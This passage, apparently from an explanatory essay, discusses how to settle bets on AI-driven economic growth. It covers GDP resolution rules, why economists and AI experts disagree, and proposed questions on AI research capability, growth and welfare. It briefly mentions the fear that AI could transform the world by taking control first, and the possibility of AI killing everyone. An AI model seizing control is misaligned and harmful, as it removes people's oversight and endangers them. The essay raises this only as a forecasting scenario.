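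The bettors also planned for revised data. If a release from the Bureau of Economic Analysis shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, they will wait for its third estimate for that quarter, and no later revision will change the result. This rule could easily matter, because GDP grows by 15.4 per cent in 2030 in the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues published. If the population grew by half a per cent that year, growth per person would be about 14.8 per cent, and the optimists would narrowly lose.

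Comparing quarters at least a year apart also prevents the exaggeration that comes from annualizing a single quarter's growth. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, equivalent to an 80-fold rise over a year, but the annual figure assumes that revenue triples in each of three more quarters.

The terms count only human beings as population, in case statisticians ever include AI systems, but they do not mention a fall in the human population. A catastrophe that killed half the population and cut output by 30 per cent would raise output per person by 40 per cent, so the optimists would win on a literal reading of the terms.

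The optimists could lose the bet even if Dario Amodei's bold forecast of 10 to 15 per cent annual growth came true. But their loss would mean that the AI 2040 scenario, in which real GDP grows by 50 per cent in 2032, had failed. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* criticises that scenario as bad economics.

### Whether the experts disagree about AI or economics

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Economists at Goldman Sachs made an early estimate of 1.5 percentage points, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek made another of 2.8. According to Asterisk Magazine, almost all the economists in the collection expect less than 3 points, while people in the AI industry expect much more, some as much as 30. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the gap between the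 lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

Discussion has not closed the gap between forecasters. In a 2022 tournament described by Asterisk Magazine, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in at least one year before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 5 per cent and the experts' was 25 per cent. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 per cent and the experts' stayed at 25. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments about AI, and their forecasts did not converge either.

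Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham believes that forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking people to forecast growth assuming that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert 5.3 per cent. Forecasts also varied more within each group than between the groups.

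This is better evidence than a collection of published forecasts, because everyone was considering the same AI. But Karger and colleagues capped forecasts at 10 per cent when they pooled them, which hides how far apart the most extreme views are. Their 52 AI experts were also much less bullish than the insiders on Cunningham's list. A debate in Asterisk still supports their conclusion. In it, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent if AI automates the vast majority of tasks, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent once AI had spread throughout the economy.

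### When nobody can pay, or growth misses the event

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone cannot collect if they are right. Financial markets are not a good substitute for such a bet. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says that the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish, such as buying shares in Nvidia. Those shares pay off if AI booms, but investors could not benefit from them if AI killed everyone.

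One solution is to pay the pessimist first. A sceptic could hand over $100 today and receive $125 in 2034 if humanity has survived. Ignoring interest, the sceptic breaks even if the chance of extinction by then is 20 per cent. The sceptic must still trust the pessimist to save the money.

AI could also transform the world without raising growth, for example by taking control first, as Kokotajlo fears. A forum post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, suggests less dramatically that governments could stop powerful AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. A second measure can help. In an earlier bet with Ted Sanders, Barnett also wins if world energy consumption exceeds 130 per cent of its previous peak, which might reveal a machine economy missing from the GDP figures.

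### Three questions about one singularity

The questions below give change, growth and welfare the same deadline, the end of 2033.

| | What must happen | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Without human help, an AI system beats the best of 20 expert researchers on at least nine of ten unpublished AI research tasks, with equal time and computing power | A test by METR, which chooses the tasks and experts in advance |
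| Growth | US real GDP is at least 20 per cent above its prior peak in some quarter, and at least 20 per cent higher again a year later | Third estimates from the Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Welfare | An index of median income and life expectancy in the United States rises at least 1.9-fold between 2025 and 2033 | The Census Bureau for real median household income, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for life expectancy |

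The change question is a stricter version of one discussed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), where Erdil and Kokotajlo considered whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50, but they would need a way to judge who was right. A contest provides one, and it avoids the problem of scale because it only ranks results. It covers only AI research, so a yes would not show that AI had reached superhuman intelligence in Vinge's sense. The bettors should also pay for the contest and cancel the bet if it never takes place, because otherwise a no might only mean that nobody had run it.

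The growth question requires growth to meet Nordhaus's threshold for two years, because a singularity is supposed to last. It uses total GDP, so a fall in population cannot produce a yes by raising GDP per person.

For welfare, the index is a simplified form of Jones and Klenow's formula:

ln(index) = ln(income in 2033 / income in 2025) + 5 × (rise in life expectancy / life expectancy in 2025).

The threshold of 1.9 comes from applying the pace of the earlier test, a fivefold rise in 20 years, to eight years. If median income rose by 40 per cent and life expectancy went from 80 to 85, the total would be 0.34 + 0.31 = 0.65, which corresponds to a rise of just over 1.9-fold. A boom that enriched only the owners of capital would not reach the threshold, because the median household's income would hardly move. The index leaves out leisure and free goods. It would also leave out people who died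 before 2033, so the answer should be no if the population has fallen by more than 5 per cent.

Asking about change and growth separately also shows where people disagree. Suppose one person puts the chance of a yes on change at 50 per cent, and the chance of a yes on growth if that change happens at 4 per cent. Another says 5 per cent and 40 per cent. If neither expects such growth without the change in AI, both put the overall chance of a yes on growth at 2 per cent, but the first doubts that the change would bring such growth, while the second doubts that the change will happen. Moll and Imas are closer to the first position. They could bet alongside Kokotajlo on change and against MacAskill on growth without contradicting themselves.
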